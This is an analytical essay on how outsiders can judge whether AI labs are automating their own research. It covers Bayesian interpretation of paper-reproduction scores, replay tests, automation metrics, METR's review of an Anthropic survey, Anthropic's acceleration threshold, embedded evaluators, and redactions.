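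Help of this kind could account for a modest acceleration, but it does not easily explain Cotra's tenfold uplift. If agents left a fifth of the work untouched and the mix of work stayed the same, researchers could become at most five times as fast. So if AI has really doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, either agents already help with much of the thinking, or experiments that are easy to run have replaced a lot of it. If neither is true, AI contributed less to the speedup than METR believes. The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI.

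## What can an outsider infer from a reproduction score?

A reproduction score is evidence of whether an AI system can run a lab's experiment cycle, which outsiders can't observe directly. Running the cycle means choosing an idea, coding it, testing it at small scale and judging whether the result justifies a larger run. How much an outsider can learn from the score depends on how much the scores of systems that can run the cycle would differ from the scores of systems that can't.

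### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system can run the cycle. A capable system would get a high score 90% of the time, and an incapable one 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 90 of the 100 capable ones and 450 of the 900 incapable ones would score high, so a high score raises the estimate to 90 out of 540, or about 17%. The other 10 capable systems and 450 incapable ones would score low, so a low score cuts the estimate to 10 out of 460, or about 2%.

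The general formula is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{capable}\mid\text{score}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

Here p is the starting estimate, a is how often capable systems get that score, and b is how often incapable ones do. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio a/b. For a high score the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which is weak evidence that the system is capable. For a low score it is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which is much stronger evidence that it is not.

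The final estimate also depends on the starting one. Someone who began at 50%, perhaps because of METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, would end at 64% after a high score and 17% after a low one.

### Why the two probabilities are hard to set

A 50% chance that an incapable system scores high is reasonable because a reproduction test removes much of what makes lab research hard. The paper supplies the idea and a number to aim for, the experiment fits on a few chips, and test designers often exclude papers that don't reproduce. GPT-6 Astra did well at rebuilding biological models from papers, yet OpenAI judged it to be below a good mid-career research engineer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that real research has vaguer goals, longer projects and messier feedback than benchmarks in general, so rising scores can show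 that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

A capable system can also score low because a test that starts from an empty folder provides neither the lab's working code nor colleagues who would answer a question or redirect a failing attempt. Small compute budgets are a less convincing explanation, since the failed attempts in RECLAIM left most of their compute unused.

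Testers also mostly run public models, often cheap ones. A low score may be accurate for the model they tested and still be weak evidence about a stronger one that a lab hasn't released.

Suppose capable systems often fail tests that start from scratch, so that only 60% of them score high. If half of the incapable ones still do, a low score hardly matters:

| Invented case | Capable systems that score high | Incapable systems that score high | Estimate after a high score | Estimate after a low score |
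|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Capable systems often fail | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| The test is hard for both | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for from-scratch tests, because if 40% of capable systems fail a test, most incapable ones should fail it too. Success on such a test is more informative than failure. The reverse is true of easier tests, in which the agent gets the authors' code. Once nearly every model passes, neither result is very informative. If 99% of capable systems and 95% of incapable ones score high, a high score raises the estimate only from 10% to 10.4%.

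High scores on several tests count as separate evidence only if the tests have different weaknesses. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of 1.8 for each of five tests would raise the estimate from 10% to 68%. But if all five tests supply the answer in advance, an incapable system that does well on one will probably do well on the others for the same reason, and the true increase will be much smaller.

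Companies can also choose which scores to publish. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results voluntarily but warn that they may leave out weak ones. If an incapable system has an independent 50% chance of a high score on each of five tests, it will get at least one high score 97% of the time. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to a single good score unless the company committed to the test in advance.

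### Replaying a lab's past experiments

Several other measures would be closer to a lab's own work, but outsiders can't run most of them.

| Measure | What it would show | Who could run it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying past experiments with the outcome hidden | Whether a system can tell which ideas worked | The lab, or evaluators with access to its records | The model may already know the outcome, and rejected ideas often have none |
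| Tests on internal code | Whether a system can change and debug the lab's software | The lab | Someone has already chosen the problem |
| Metrics of AI R&D automation | How much work the lab has handed to AI, and with what effects | Mostly the lab, with some public estimates | Hiring or new chips can change the same numbers |
| Evaluators inside the lab | How fast the lab is progressing, and why | Organisations that the lab admits | Outsiders can't check evidence that the lab redacts |

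In a replay, the lab would restore its code and records to their state on some past date. The agent would see the ideas researchers were considering then, and would either predict which ones worked or run its own small experiments and recommend some. The lab would then compare the agent's choices with what happened and with what its researchers chose at the time. This would test judgment about ideas, which a reproduction test doesn't measure.

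Chan and colleagues cite a similar early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The predictions were about benchmark results, not a lab's decisions about large runs.

A lab also lacks some of the results it would need to grade the agent. Suppose it tested 100 changes last year and included 15 of them in a large run. If the agent chooses one of the other 85, nobody knows how that change would have performed at full scale. Even for the 15, the lab usually has no large run without the change for comparison. A replay would therefore work best for results at small and medium scale, where the lab has proper baselines.

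The model may also have seen the answer in training. If its training data is recent, it may have read a paper that describes the winning method, as happened with InnovationEval. If the lab has also trained the model on its own code, the current version of that code will contain the changes the lab kept. The safest replays would use decisions made after the model's training data ends, but few of those may have a known outcome.

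The result would be imprecise with few cases. If an agent picked the better of two ideas in 26 of 40 past decisions, its success rate would be 65%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from just under 50% to 78%, so the agent might have been guessing.

Tests on internal code are easier to build, and labs already have them, but strong models soon reach the maximum score. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

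### Measuring automation as it happens

An outsider could ask what a lab already uses an AI system for, instead of testing what the system could do. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for this purpose. Paper reproduction belongs to the first, which covers AI performance on research tasks. Most of the others concern the company, such as how its researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work has defects, and which actions agents may take without a person's approval.

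One of the simpler metrics is compute's share of all spending on AI R&D. If a lab spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, the share is 80%. If compute spending rises to $9 billion while staff costs stay the same, the share rises to 90%. Agents may have taken over work that new employees would have done, or the lab may simply have bought more chips for a larger training run. Another metric, how the lab divides its compute between activities, could help distinguish these explanations, since heavy use of agents would increase the compute used to run models inside the company. This is why Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics are most useful in combination.

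They also suggest experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Suppose the three groups solve 60%, 70% and 85% of a set of research problems. The people still add something, because the AI solves more problems with them than without them. If AI alone also reached 85%, the people would add nothing measurable on those problems. This comparison would be better evidence of how much a lab depends on its researchers than an agent's score alone, but it would take many hours of skilled people's time. The result would also depend on the people's expertise and the choice of tasks.

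Outsiders can estimate a few of the metrics from public sources, including the number of researchers and the division of compute. Companies would have to supply most of the rest. For sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals or averages made public. Publishing only totals or averages protects individual companies but can hide an important change at one of them. If four labs devote 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their compute to running research agents, the average is 25%. If the first lab jumps to 50%, the average rises only to 35%, and the public can't tell which lab changed.

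### METR's review of an internal survey

Evidence from inside a lab isn't always better than a public test. In May 2026, METR explained in its review why Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk from automated research.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%, though only the second group's estimates would support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

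Five employees at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

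One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered that report inaccurate. The survey's wording may also have influenced participants. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model required a stricter level of protection, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

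METR also objected that ruling out full automation, as Anthropic had tried to do, doesn't rule out an enormous speedup in progress. AI could, for example, do all the engineering and analysis while people chose the direction. The same objection applies to the worked example. Even if an outsider knew for certain that no system could run the whole experiment cycle, AI could still be making a lab much faster.

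METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of outside evidence, and says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied solely on Anthropic's report. Some of that outside evidence came from months of public use, so weak internal evidence is a bigger problem for a model that a lab hasn't released.

### A threshold based on the pace of progress

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has a threshold for automated AI research that doesn't involve a score on any task. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

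One way for a system to qualify is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, for example, a system that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify.

The other, "dramatic acceleration", requires AI capabilities to progress, or Anthropic to expect them to progress, at least twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

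Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and better algorithms make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two normal years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually fall well short of this.

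An outsider can't tell from a reproduction score whether a lab has met this condition, because the condition is about how fast models improve over time. The score can still help explain why a lab sped up. If the lab's best agents failed even simple research tasks at the time, new staff or a new training method would be a more likely cause than automation.

In 2025, one of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research was closer to a job test, since it required the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Models don't outgrow a threshold based on the pace of progress as they outgrow tests, but measuring a trend takes time. Anthropic can also act on an expected doubling of that pace, which reduces the delay but depends on the company's forecast.

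Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is disputed. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the condition for acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's November assessment. METR's main estimate from benchmarks was an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a margin of error that spans two, so the public data can't settle the question.

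Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its leadership or oversight bodies decide whether the redactions are significant. As a partial check, the company promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object.

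OpenAI doesn't use a reproduction score as its threshold either, though it has used a shortened PaperBench as one of several tests for judging whether a model reaches its High level. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but leaves them to set their own capability thresholds, and it doesn't mention reproducing papers.

### Evaluators inside the lab

When METR reviewed the survey, Anthropic could still veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions. It gave up that power under a new arrangement announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages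 its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

Evaluators with this access can ask why a number changed, which nobody can do with a published score. They can also compare a survey with usage records or ask to see failed experiments. But they depend on the company to let them in and on its staff to mention what matters. METR has access by agreement and lacks a bank examiner's legal authority to demand information.

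Anthropic can also require METR to remove some information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models work. Сизов reports that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

How much redaction hinders outsiders depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents acting against the wishes of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions METR noted, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Redactions mattered much more in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's progress. The difference is understandable, because data on why a lab's models are improving can also help competitors improve theirs.

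### Weighing secrecy against verification

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was the risk of speeding up other developers. Its policy also lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction. In October, Anthropic also said that some of the information could help malicious actors and that details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive.

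The concern about speeding up others is reasonable. If a lab published a better training method as proof of rapid progress, it would help every other lab progress faster too. But redacting the method also protects the company's commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. METR is in a better position to judge, so its right to comment on redactions is valuable.

Secrecy is harder to defend when a company could release its conclusions without revealing its methods. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, while adding in the private version of the report that it seemed plausible the speed had more than doubled. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But publishing the uncertainty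 would have revealed nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, and the uncertainty mattered because the policy's threshold is a doubling.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them as necessary for having an assessment at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the evidence even if the company objected, though the public still might not.

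Even complete access wouldn't make an evaluator's judgment repeatable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anyone with the model and enough money can rerun a reproduction test and look for mistakes.

Evaluators inside a lab could connect the two kinds of evidence by running a public reproduction test on each new internal model and publishing the score with their judgment of how much research that model can do. After enough models, outsiders could replace the invented 90% and 50% in the worked example with real data. They could also better interpret a high score from a company that admits no evaluators.
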